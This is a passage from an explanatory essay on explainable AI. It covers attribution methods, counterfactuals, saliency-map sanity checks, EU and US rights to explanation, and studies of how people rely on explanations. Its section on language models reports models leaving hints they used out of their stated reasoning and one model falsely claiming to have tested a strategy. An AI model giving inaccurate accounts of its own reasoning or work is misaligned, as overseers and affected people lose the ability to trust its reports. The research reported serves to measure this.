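If the user knows only that V2 is true, the totals for G1, G2 and G3 are 1, −3 and 4. G3 leads G2 by 7, and the two unknown inputs can change that gap by at most 2, so the program can rule out G2. It then prompts the user for V3. If V3 is true, G1 leads G3 by 6 to 0. V1 can change this gap by only 1, so the program concludes G1 without prompting for V1.

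"V2 and V3 are true" is therefore a sufficient reason for G1, whatever V1 is. But checking all eight possible cases shows that G1 wins whenever V3 is true, so V2 is unnecessary. Someone who read the longer rule might think V2 mattered.

Rules are harder to test when a network has hidden units. Craven describes a later method of Gallant's that fixes the inputs named in the rule, lets the others take any allowed value, and calculates the range of activations that each unit could have. To test the rule "a patient on A is well treated" in the first two-medicine network, the method fixes A and lets B vary. H1 then lies between 0.95 and 1.00, and H2 between 0.05 and 0.95. The output unit's total could be anywhere from −5 (9.5 − 9.5 − 5) to 4.5 (10 − 0.5 − 5). This range includes both answers, so the method correctly rejects the rule.

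A total of −5 combines the lowest H1 with the highest H2. No patient produces it, because H1 is lowest when the patient is not on B and H2 is highest when the patient is on B. The method ignores such connections between hidden units, so it never accepts a false rule but sometimes rejects a true one.

A true rule can still leave out something the user needs to know. Gallant's main example is an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons, where a network diagnoses faults from eight unreliable gauges. In training, Gallant gave hydrogen faults 20 times the weight of normal operation because they were important to catch. The network can therefore report a hydrogen fault when both hydrogen gauges look normal, if the other readings fit the pattern. Those other readings are a true reason for the diagnosis, but an engineer who didn't know about the weighting could wrongly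 assume that a hydrogen fault was the most likely explanation of the readings.

### Dividing a decision between its causes

When a model has many input variables, people more often get a list of scores than a rule as the explanation for a decision. Each score, called an attribution, measures how much one input variable or feature contributed to one output. The best-known attributions use a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

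To calculate a Shapley value, start from a comparison case, known as the baseline. Switch the variables one at a time to their values in the actual case, and record how much each switch changes the output. A variable's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of switching:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of variables, the sum covers every set S that leaves out variable *i*, and v(S) is the output when the variables in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before *i*.

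Now consider an applicant with a low income and a short credit history, and two models that a bank might use:

| Applicant has | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither fault | approves | approves |
| low income only | approves | refuses |
| short history only | approves | refuses |
| both faults | refuses | refuses |

Let a refusal count as 1 and an approval as 0, and let the baseline be an applicant with neither fault. With two variables there are two orders, so each gets a weight of one half. The Shapley values for low income are:

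- Model A: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½
- Model B: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The short history also gets one half in both models. These attributions are correct, but the applicant can't tell from them what to do. Fixing either fault is enough to get the loan under model A, but model B requires fixing both, so someone who spent a year raising only their income would be refused again.

The first term in the calculation measures whether a low income is sufficient for a refusal by itself, and the second measures whether it is necessary, given the short history. Under model A each fault is necessary but not sufficient, and under model B the reverse is true. The Shapley value averages the two terms, so it is one half under both models. Weld and Bansal report that psychologists have found people give necessary causes priority over sufficient ones when they explain things. An applicant is therefore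 likely to read "one half" as meaning that fixing the fault would have helped, which is false under model B.

Scoring variables in groups can preserve the difference. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated variables, and that scores for groups can succeed. If I and H are 1 when the applicant has a low income and a short history, the two models are:

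A = I × H

B = I + H − I × H

For Model A, the pair scores 1 and each fault alone scores 0. For Model B, each fault scores 1 and the pair scores −1, so that having both doesn't count as two refusals. These scores distinguish the models, but 20 variables form more than a million groups, so somebody has to decide which ones to score. An applicant might also find the −1 hard to understand.

### What would have had to be different

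A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Under model A, the bank could tell the applicant, "We would have approved the loan if your income had been higher." Under model B, it would have to add, "and your credit history longer." Such an explanation answers the applicant's question directly, and the bank can check it by changing the inputs and running the model again.

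But a single counterfactual can leave out useful alternatives. Under model A, a longer credit history would also have been enough, and an applicant who hears only about income might not realise that they could just wait. Changing one variable may also change others. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, they will have spent less time with their employer, and a model that uses this variable might still refuse them.

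The right explanation also depends on which alternative the person has in mind. In an example from Weld and Bansal, someone asks why a network labelled a picture as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. If they wonder why the label wasn't "chickadee", the answer is the blue colour, but if they wonder why it wasn't "denim trousers", the answer is the wings and beak.

The baseline for Shapley values has the same role. The applicant might want to know why their result differed from that of a neighbour with an equally low income but a long credit history. With the neighbour as the baseline, model A correctly gives the short history a score of 1 and the income a score of 0. Under model B, the neighbour would also be refused a loan, so there is no difference to explain and both scores would be 0, even though either fault alone is enough for a refusal.

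The smallest change to an image that alters a network's answer may be useless as an explanation. Weld and Bansal show a well-known photograph of a panda that an image network labels as a gibbon once someone adds a pattern too faint to see. It is a true counterfactual that the network would have labelled the photograph a gibbon if it had contained this pattern, but that doesn't help anyone understand how the network recognises pandas. A useful search for counterfactuals has to be limited to changes that people can recognise and that could really happen.

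### Why a positive score doesn't mean "more would help"

Most models also use variables such as income that can change by small amounts, and an applicant might ask whether earning slightly more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular kinds of attribution, can't reliably answer this question. SHAP applies Shapley values to machine-learning models. Integrated gradients adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from the baseline to the actual case.

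Both kinds of attribution are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output for the baseline. They are also linear. If a model adds together a separate function of each variable, each variable's score depends only on that variable's function.

A model with one variable is enough to show the problem, because completeness then fixes the attribution:

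attribution = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

Suppose an applicant earning £30,000 gets an approval score of 0.4, the average score is 0.6, and the attribution for income is −0.2. Two models could both produce these numbers even if, around £30,000, the score rises with income in one but falls in the other, where it rises only at higher incomes. A small pay rise would then help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second. An applicant with an average score would get an attribution of zero, however sharply the score changed with income.

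The theorem extends this to many variables. Any behaviour near the applicant can occur with any attribution, provided that models of that type can vary freely elsewhere, as most neural networks can. Someone who uses the attribution alone to infer that behaviour therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing. The theorem doesn't cover the two credit models, because their inputs are only yes or no, but they show a similar failure.

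These are worst-case results, and ordinary training might rarely produce such models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, then compared the real effect on the output with the effect inferred from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the slope near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results matter less because the tests changed single pixels, which people seldom ask about.

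People have drawn practical conclusions from such scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the study's measure of patient survival. Those rules may have had no effect, but a score near zero does not establish that.

Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly with different inputs. To find out whether the output responds to a variable, an investigator can try *n* random changes and look for a response. The chance of detecting one is at least:

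1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (*L*δ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest response that matters, δ is the largest change tried, and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. If these are 0.01, 0.05 and 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a response, with no false alarms. For ten variables that might act together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed. A bank could easily run its model that many times, but the runs needed grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the method is infeasible for thousands of pixels.

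### Maps that barely depend on the network

Before studying whether attribution maps of images reveal planted shortcuts, Julius Adebayo worked on the more basic question of whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal when the weights are replaced.

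| Method | What it shows | After the weights are random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output for each pixel | map changes |
| GradCAM | slopes at a late layer | map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | slopes, with negative ones set to zero on the way back | almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | the previous two combined | almost no change |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | slopes multiplied by pixel values or by their distance from a baseline | outline remains, signs scrambled |

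The maps that didn't change looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a neural network. The methods in the last row have a different problem. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, each black pixel has a value of zero, so its product with the slope is also zero, and the shape of the digit shows up even if the slopes are random. The correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but only if the comparison took account of plus and minus signs. A person looking at the maps could easily miss this.

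The group also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but could only guess on new ones, yet some of their maps looked plausible. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing the checks.

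The result depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and trained each network to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the right object and its maps differed from those of a random network. When an image has only one object, maps from trained and random networks may both outline it because there is little else to outline. Guided backpropagation may therefore be more useful than the 2018 results suggest, but people could not have learned this from how convincing its maps looked.

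Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map could change completely with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new type of image network and finds that the maps change considerably when the weights are random. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees." To test that, researchers would have to alter the highlighted regions and see whether the network's answer changed more than when they altered others.

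Researchers in 2025 also applied the comparison with random networks to probes and sparse autoencoders. In some of the more demanding tests from 2026, researchers check an explanation by intervening in the model, as Tigges and colleagues did with their descriptions of neurons. But those descriptions cover a neuron's behaviour across many texts, so someone explaining a single answer still has to find out which neurons mattered for it.

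### When two explanations disagree

Different explanation methods often give different answers about the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they ran into this in their daily work. In a separate online study, 86% of responses showed that people either resolved the disagreement arbitrarily, such as by choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

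Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose one gives Shapley values for the refused applicant, and the other scores each fault by whether mending it alone would change the decision:

| | Shapley values | Effect of mending one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Model B | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |

The second method is better for an applicant who can fix only one fault. But its zeros for model B could suggest that neither fault matters, even though either one is enough for a refusal. Averaging the two methods would only make the scores harder to interpret. It would be better to choose the method based on what the applicant wants to know.

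### Language models that explain themselves

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will usually produce fluent, sensible reasons. To find out whether these are the real reasons, researchers need independent evidence of how the model reached the answer.

Anthropic published a study in March 2025 that traced how features inside Claude affected one another as it wrote. According to TIME, the researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Claude was already representing "rabbit" at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. When they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar". The researchers had found and tested a reason for one word choice without having to understand the rest of the model.

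The same study looked at how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate is enough to pick out 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the one.

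That is a correct way to add, but it isn't what the network did. Claude wasn't necessarily trying to mislead anyone. It could have learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and learned to add separately, with nothing in training to make the two match. The mismatch is harmless in arithmetic, but it would matter if a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's name and then gave their income as the reason.

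Researchers can look for such omissions without examining a model's internals by asking a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the model doesn't mention it, the stated reasons have left out a cause. When Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. These figures are for the reasoning that the models wrote before they answered, which people might expect to be more reliable than an explanation given afterwards. Both models are now old, and current models' rates may be quite different.

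Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input. People can test a step by changing it and having the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step. If the answer changes, the step mattered, but something the model never wrote down, such as a hint, may have mattered too.

More recent readings of models' internals have contradicted one model's account of itself and supported another's. Mythos 5.1 falsely reported that it had tested a game strategy, and its activations conflicted with that report. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 said which sport it was thinking of, its answer depended on the internal state it described. But naming a sport is much simpler than explaining a medical recommendation, and neither example shows how often a model's stated reasons are true.

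Tracing a model's internal computation for every answer would also take a lot of work. Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, explaining 1,000 loan decisions would take 3,000 hours, well over a year of full-time work. If a bank only wants to know whether an applicant's name affected the decision, it can change only the name and run the model several times with each version of the application.

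## Explanation: what it does for the people who receive it

An explanation that helps a loan applicant may be useless to a loan officer, and vice versa. The applicant may want to understand a refusal, challenge it, or get a different answer next time. Unlike the bank, the applicant can't rerun the model with a different name to see whether the result changes, and has to rely on what the bank reveals. A loan officer who sees the model's advice before deciding needs to work out whether it is right in this case.

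European and American law gives people in the applicant's position some right to know the reasons for a decision. The right exists so that people can defend their own interests, so it doesn't depend on showing that the reasons make decisions more accurate. Explanations for loan officers and doctors, however, are meant to improve decisions, and researchers have tested whether they do.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

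The leading European case, the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but the firm objected that its method was a trade secret.

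Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. It had also sent her a score showing very good credit, which can't have been the reason for the refusal.

An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went back to court. An expert then listed what she would need to receive, including the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check her own. The Austrian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the law required that much disclosure.

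Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this amounts to a right to an explanation. The company must explain in plain language the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used.

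A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise or easy to understand. It also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. For a case like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

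The best counterfactuals to give depend on what the person wants to do with them. The expert's examples of the data behind CK's score were her date of birth, address and sex. Knowing that a different date of birth would have helped is no use to someone who only wants a phone contract. But CK could use it to argue that her age was a bad reason to refuse her, or to correct the date if the company had it wrong. The Court ties the right to an explanation to this second purpose, because people are entitled to contest an automated decision and can't do so effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

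A company can't refuse to give an explanation just because doing so would reveal a trade secret. It has to submit the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person can see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

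A court that is given the details can also check whether an explanation is true. CK could see that something was wrong because her good score didn't fit the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false but plausible explanation, she would have had no way to tell. A court with the formula and her data could have the score recalculated.

### The AI Act and American credit notices

The GDPR right may not help an applicant if a loan officer makes the final decision, because the decision is then not solely automated. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* can still apply. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's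 *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments passed in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the amendments don't change the date of any obligation they don't specifically address. If they don't address Article 86, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But a bank could reply that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that the rules for high-risk systems have not started, so applicants can be confident of the right only from December 2027.

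In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons when they deny someone credit. The reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored," as quoted in the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023).

The CFPB has since archived that circular. In May 2025 it also withdrew an earlier one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), about credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the statute or the regulation. A lender that uses a neural network must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, but has less official advice on how to produce them.

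An American notice can be accurate and still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. "Low income and short credit history" would correctly state the main reasons under both of the earlier credit models, but only one of the models would approve an applicant who fixed just one of those problems. The European court's suggestion would help someone reapplying more, because they would learn what would have changed the result.

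### Whether these rights require anyone to read the network

None of these rules obviously requires access to a network's internal representations. The applicant needs to know how the result depended on their data, and a lender can usually find this out by changing the data and running the model again. The Court thought that showing how variations in the data change the result could be enough to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied". It rejected a complex formula as an explanation, even though a formula describes the calculation exactly. To explain a system's role under Article 86, an organisation has to describe what its staff did with the output, and the network doesn't contain that information.

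The law fits Craven's distinction between explanation and validation. A company can keep using a network that nobody fully understands, as long as it can give true and useful reasons for each decision.

If a lender used a language model to read an applicant's bank statements and covering letter, examining the model's features could suggest which changes to those documents to test. But the applicant would receive the test result rather than a description of features. For example, the lender might tell them that the model would have approved the loan without one particular sentence in the letter.

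### Readable prices and unnoticed mistakes

For the loan officer, the usual argument is that someone who can see how a model works will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a model.

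In the first experiment, some people saw a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one that used eight variables. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and the other half saw the model as a black box. These four groups saw the same flats and the same predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model. A fifth group had no model.

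People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at guessing its predictions. This was the most comprehensible version by the Osnabrück standard, which measures whether people can apply a description to new cases. But they followed its predictions on ordinary flats no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable black box. They should have followed the model more closely, since it was more accurate than they were on average.

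The last flat was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom without considering the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights moved away from this prediction less than people who couldn't. Seeing the weights had made them worse at correcting the mistake. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

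In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before hearing about the model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far they moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's estimate − first estimate|

If someone first says $1 million, the model predicts $1.4 million and they settle on $1.1 million, the weight they gave the model's prediction is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. People gave about the same weight to the simple readable model and the eight-variable black box. This time, though, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting it on the unusual flats.

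The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the flat itself, and that thinking about the price first had protected them. They tested the first idea in the fourth experiment by warning some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse again. With it, participants corrected the model more whichever display they saw, and the difference between the two displays was no longer significant.

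The participants were lay people pricing flats with a simple linear model, so the results may not apply to a professional who uses one system every day. The results still show that predicting a model's answers is a different ability from telling when those answers are wrong.

### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

Professionals had similar difficulty in a later study. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians could review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians could catch a biased model by reviewing its logic. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part.

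Clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On two cases without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases, each with a prediction from an AI model. Three of the predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw attribution maps, which were heatmaps laid over the X-ray.

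| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One of the biased models predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap for this model that highlighted bones instead of lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians who saw this evidence of the fault still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

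Jabbour and colleagues estimated that heatmaps for the biased models gave a benefit of 2.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have offset less than two-thirds of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost by seeing the biased predictions.

The study shows that a hospital can't count on heatmaps to protect patients from a biased model. Clinicians who received heatmaps did no worse with either kind of model, so the study doesn't show that heatmaps made them more gullible.

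### Following advice and judging it

Critics of explanations often make a stronger claim, that reasons make people more likely to do what the system recommends without making them better at judging it. Overall accuracy can't settle this. Suppose a decision has two possible answers, and let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right. People follow a share *r* of its correct advice and a share *w* of its wrong advice. Then:

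accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

If the system is right 80% of the time and people follow 80% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice, they are right in 72% of cases. Now consider two explanations:

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Explanation that persuades | 90% | 70% | 78% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 80% | 30% | 78% |

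Both explanations raise accuracy by six points. But the first does so only because the system is usually right, and it makes people miss more of the system's errors. If a loan officer or a doctor is there to catch those errors, the first explanation makes them worse at that job. To tell the two kinds of explanation apart, an experiment has to include wrong advice and report the results for it separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, used only correct advice, so its good result could have come from either kind.

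A recent experiment did separate them, and its results support the critics. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI system more when a language model explained its predictions. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and people's overall accuracy hardly changed. They were best at telling good predictions from bad ones when they saw the prediction alone. Language models can argue fluently for almost any answer, so persuasive explanations of wrong predictions could become a more common problem than confusing heatmaps.

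*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The review also found over-reliance or related biases in that study and two others, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or people were short of time.

London would judge a medical system by trials rather than by whether anyone can explain it, and it is reasonable to judge explanations the same way. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles about classification tasks. To compare results across tasks, Haag divided each difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

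| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people who have the AI alone. A difference of 0.52 raises this to about 70%, but that includes the benefit of the AI's predictions, which seem to account for most of the improvement. The studies with a high risk of bias reported a difference of 0.28 between AI with and without explanations, so poor methods have probably made explanations look more useful than they are.

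Counterfactual explanations had an average effect of −0.02 in these studies, but that is no reason to drop them from credit notices. The participants were trying to choose the right answer, whereas a refused applicant already knows the decision and wants to know what would change it.

### Whether the explanations were just bad

Defenders of explanations can reply that researchers have mostly tested poor ones, or ones that didn't suit the task. The heatmaps in the clinicians' study are an example. To use one, a doctor had to notice that the colour was on the bones, remember that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence such as "This model predicts pneumonia mainly because the patient is old" would have been easier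 to act on, but the study didn't test one.

Some evidence suggests that people benefit more from better explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) gave 76 dermatologists a system that described features of a mole in the terms dermatologists normally use and marked where they were. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with the system's prediction alone, then the same images with the explanation as well. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. An earlier version, which displayed every explanation the system produced, including doubtful ones, had not led to a significant improvement. The new version displayed only the explanation with the highest confidence.

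The gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the images again. Chanda and colleagues think this probably matters little, because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. Randomising the order would have controlled for it better.

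The explanations also may not have given the reasons for the system's diagnoses. The network had one output for the diagnosis and another for the features of the mole, so it could have listed features that had little effect on its diagnosis. Such a list could still help a dermatologist notice something they had missed.

The usual attribution maps bring even smaller gains. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

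Even a wrong prediction can be useful if the explanation makes people think again. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a 2025 study of people reading radiology reports, some participants who had been wrong changed to the right answer after seeing the reasons for the AI's prediction, which was also wrong. Defenders of AI explanations hope for this effect, but it won't happen if the reasons sound convincing.

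Haag argues that an explanation has to suit the task, because people have to work harder when information comes in the wrong form. That could be why no type of explanation was clearly best across all the studies. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support. But if people use this argument only after an experiment has failed, they can excuse any disappointing explanation by saying it didn't suit the task. Researchers need to predict which explanation will suit a task, then test it with both correct and wrong advice.

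The defenders are probably right that better explanations would help more than the heatmaps did, but the critics have the stronger evidence about the explanations researchers have tested so far, which on average add little to a prediction. A hospital shouldn't assume that adding an explanation will get its doctors to catch errors.

The person using a system may also be badly placed to find its general faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their model's weakness by reading its weights. They noticed the weight on bathrooms and invented flats to exploit it. Many of the participants could see the same weights, but they were busy pricing one flat at a time. Similarly, each clinician saw only three biased predictions, while an auditor could compare hundreds of heatmaps and notice how often the model relied on bones. The hospital could then fix the model, or at least warn doctors not to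 rely on it for patients over 80. Doctors could follow that warning without interpreting a heatmap.

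## Refinement: checking what training did to expert rules

Experts who build their rules into a neural network need to see how training has changed those rules. Some changes may be corrections, and others may reflect chance patterns in a small dataset. The experts are well placed to tell the difference, but only if someone turns the trained network back into rules they can read.

Checking what training did to expert rules works only if the readable rules are true of the network and their terms still mean what the experts intended. Towell and Shavlik tried the whole process with KBANN in 1993. They called their earlier work on KBANN a dead end in one sense, because it produced accurate networks whose refined knowledge nobody could access.

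### Turning rules into a network

Their main task was to recognise promoters in the bacterium *E. coli*. They had 53 promoters and 53 other stretches of DNA, each 57 letters long, and 14 rules from the biological literature. According to the rules, RNA polymerase, the protein that copies a gene, must contact the DNA at two places, about 10 and 35 letters before the gene starts. Four alternative rules describe each place. Another four describe the "conformation" of the DNA, and are meant to ensure that the twist of the helix lines up the two places. The last two rules combine these parts.

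The rules recognised none of the 53 promoters. They classified half the sequences correctly only because they labelled every sequence a non-promoter. Each rule requires an exact match, but none of the required letters appears in every promoter. Three of the letters in the rules for the nearer place each appear with a probability of about 0.85. If they vary independently, all three occur together in only about 61% of promoters, and a promoter has to meet several other conditions too.

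Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, explain how KBANN turns such rules into a network. Each rule gets its own unit, with a weight of 4 from every condition that must be true and −4 from every condition that must be false. With *P* conditions that must be true, the bias is −4 × (*P* − ½). For the rule "A if B, C and D are true and E is false", the bias is −10, which gives these results:

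| Case | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| B, C and D true, E false | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0.88 |
| one of B, C and D missing | 8 − 10 = −2 | 0.12 |
| all four true | 12 − 4 − 10 = −2 | 0.12 |

If several rules lead to the same conclusion, each has its own hidden unit, and any of these can switch on a further unit, which has a bias of −2. Without the separate units, meeting half the conditions of one rule and half of another could trigger the conclusion even though neither rule was fully met.

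The experts may have left something out, so KBANN also includes inputs the rules don't mention and adds connections with weights near zero, which training can strengthen. The promoter network has 228 input units, four for each position in the sequence, and about 3,000 connections.

Before training, this network gives every promoter an output near 0, when the correct output is 1. If the output is 0.01, the slope of the squared error with respect to the output unit's total input is (0.01 − 1) × 0.01 × 0.99, or about −0.01, so training would barely change the weights. With cross-entropy, the slope is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, about a hundred times steeper, so Towell and Shavlik used cross-entropy.

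Although the rules were useless for recognising promoters, they gave training a good start. KBANN needed only about 15 examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. The rules didn't have to be very accurate. Adding irrelevant conditions to them did little harm, but when Towell and Shavlik reversed 30% of the conditions, the network did worse than one that started without rules.

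Expert rules can also make a network less accurate. The second task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. With the largest training set, KBANN's error rate was about two percentage points higher than an ordinary network's.

### Getting the rules back out

To extract rules, Towell and Shavlik treat every unit as either on or off. The obvious method is to search for every combination of inputs that switches a unit on. But a unit with 20 incoming connections has more than a million combinations, and even a restricted search produced 322 promoter rules with 1,582 conditions. Many of these rules were variations on a single M-of-N rule, so Towell and Shavlik designed the MofN method to look for such rules directly.

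Their example is a unit with seven incoming connections and a bias of −10.9, so the inputs must add up to more than 10.9 to switch it on. The method has six steps:

1. **Group connections with similar weights.** Three have weights near 6.1 and four have weights near 1.1.
2. **Give every connection in a group the average weight.** These are 6.1 and 1.1.
3. **Remove groups that don't matter.** One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is too little, while two strong inputs add up to 12.2 by themselves. The weak group can never change the result, so it goes.
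4. **Retrain the biases with the weights fixed.** The earlier steps may have changed when some units switch on, though not in this example.
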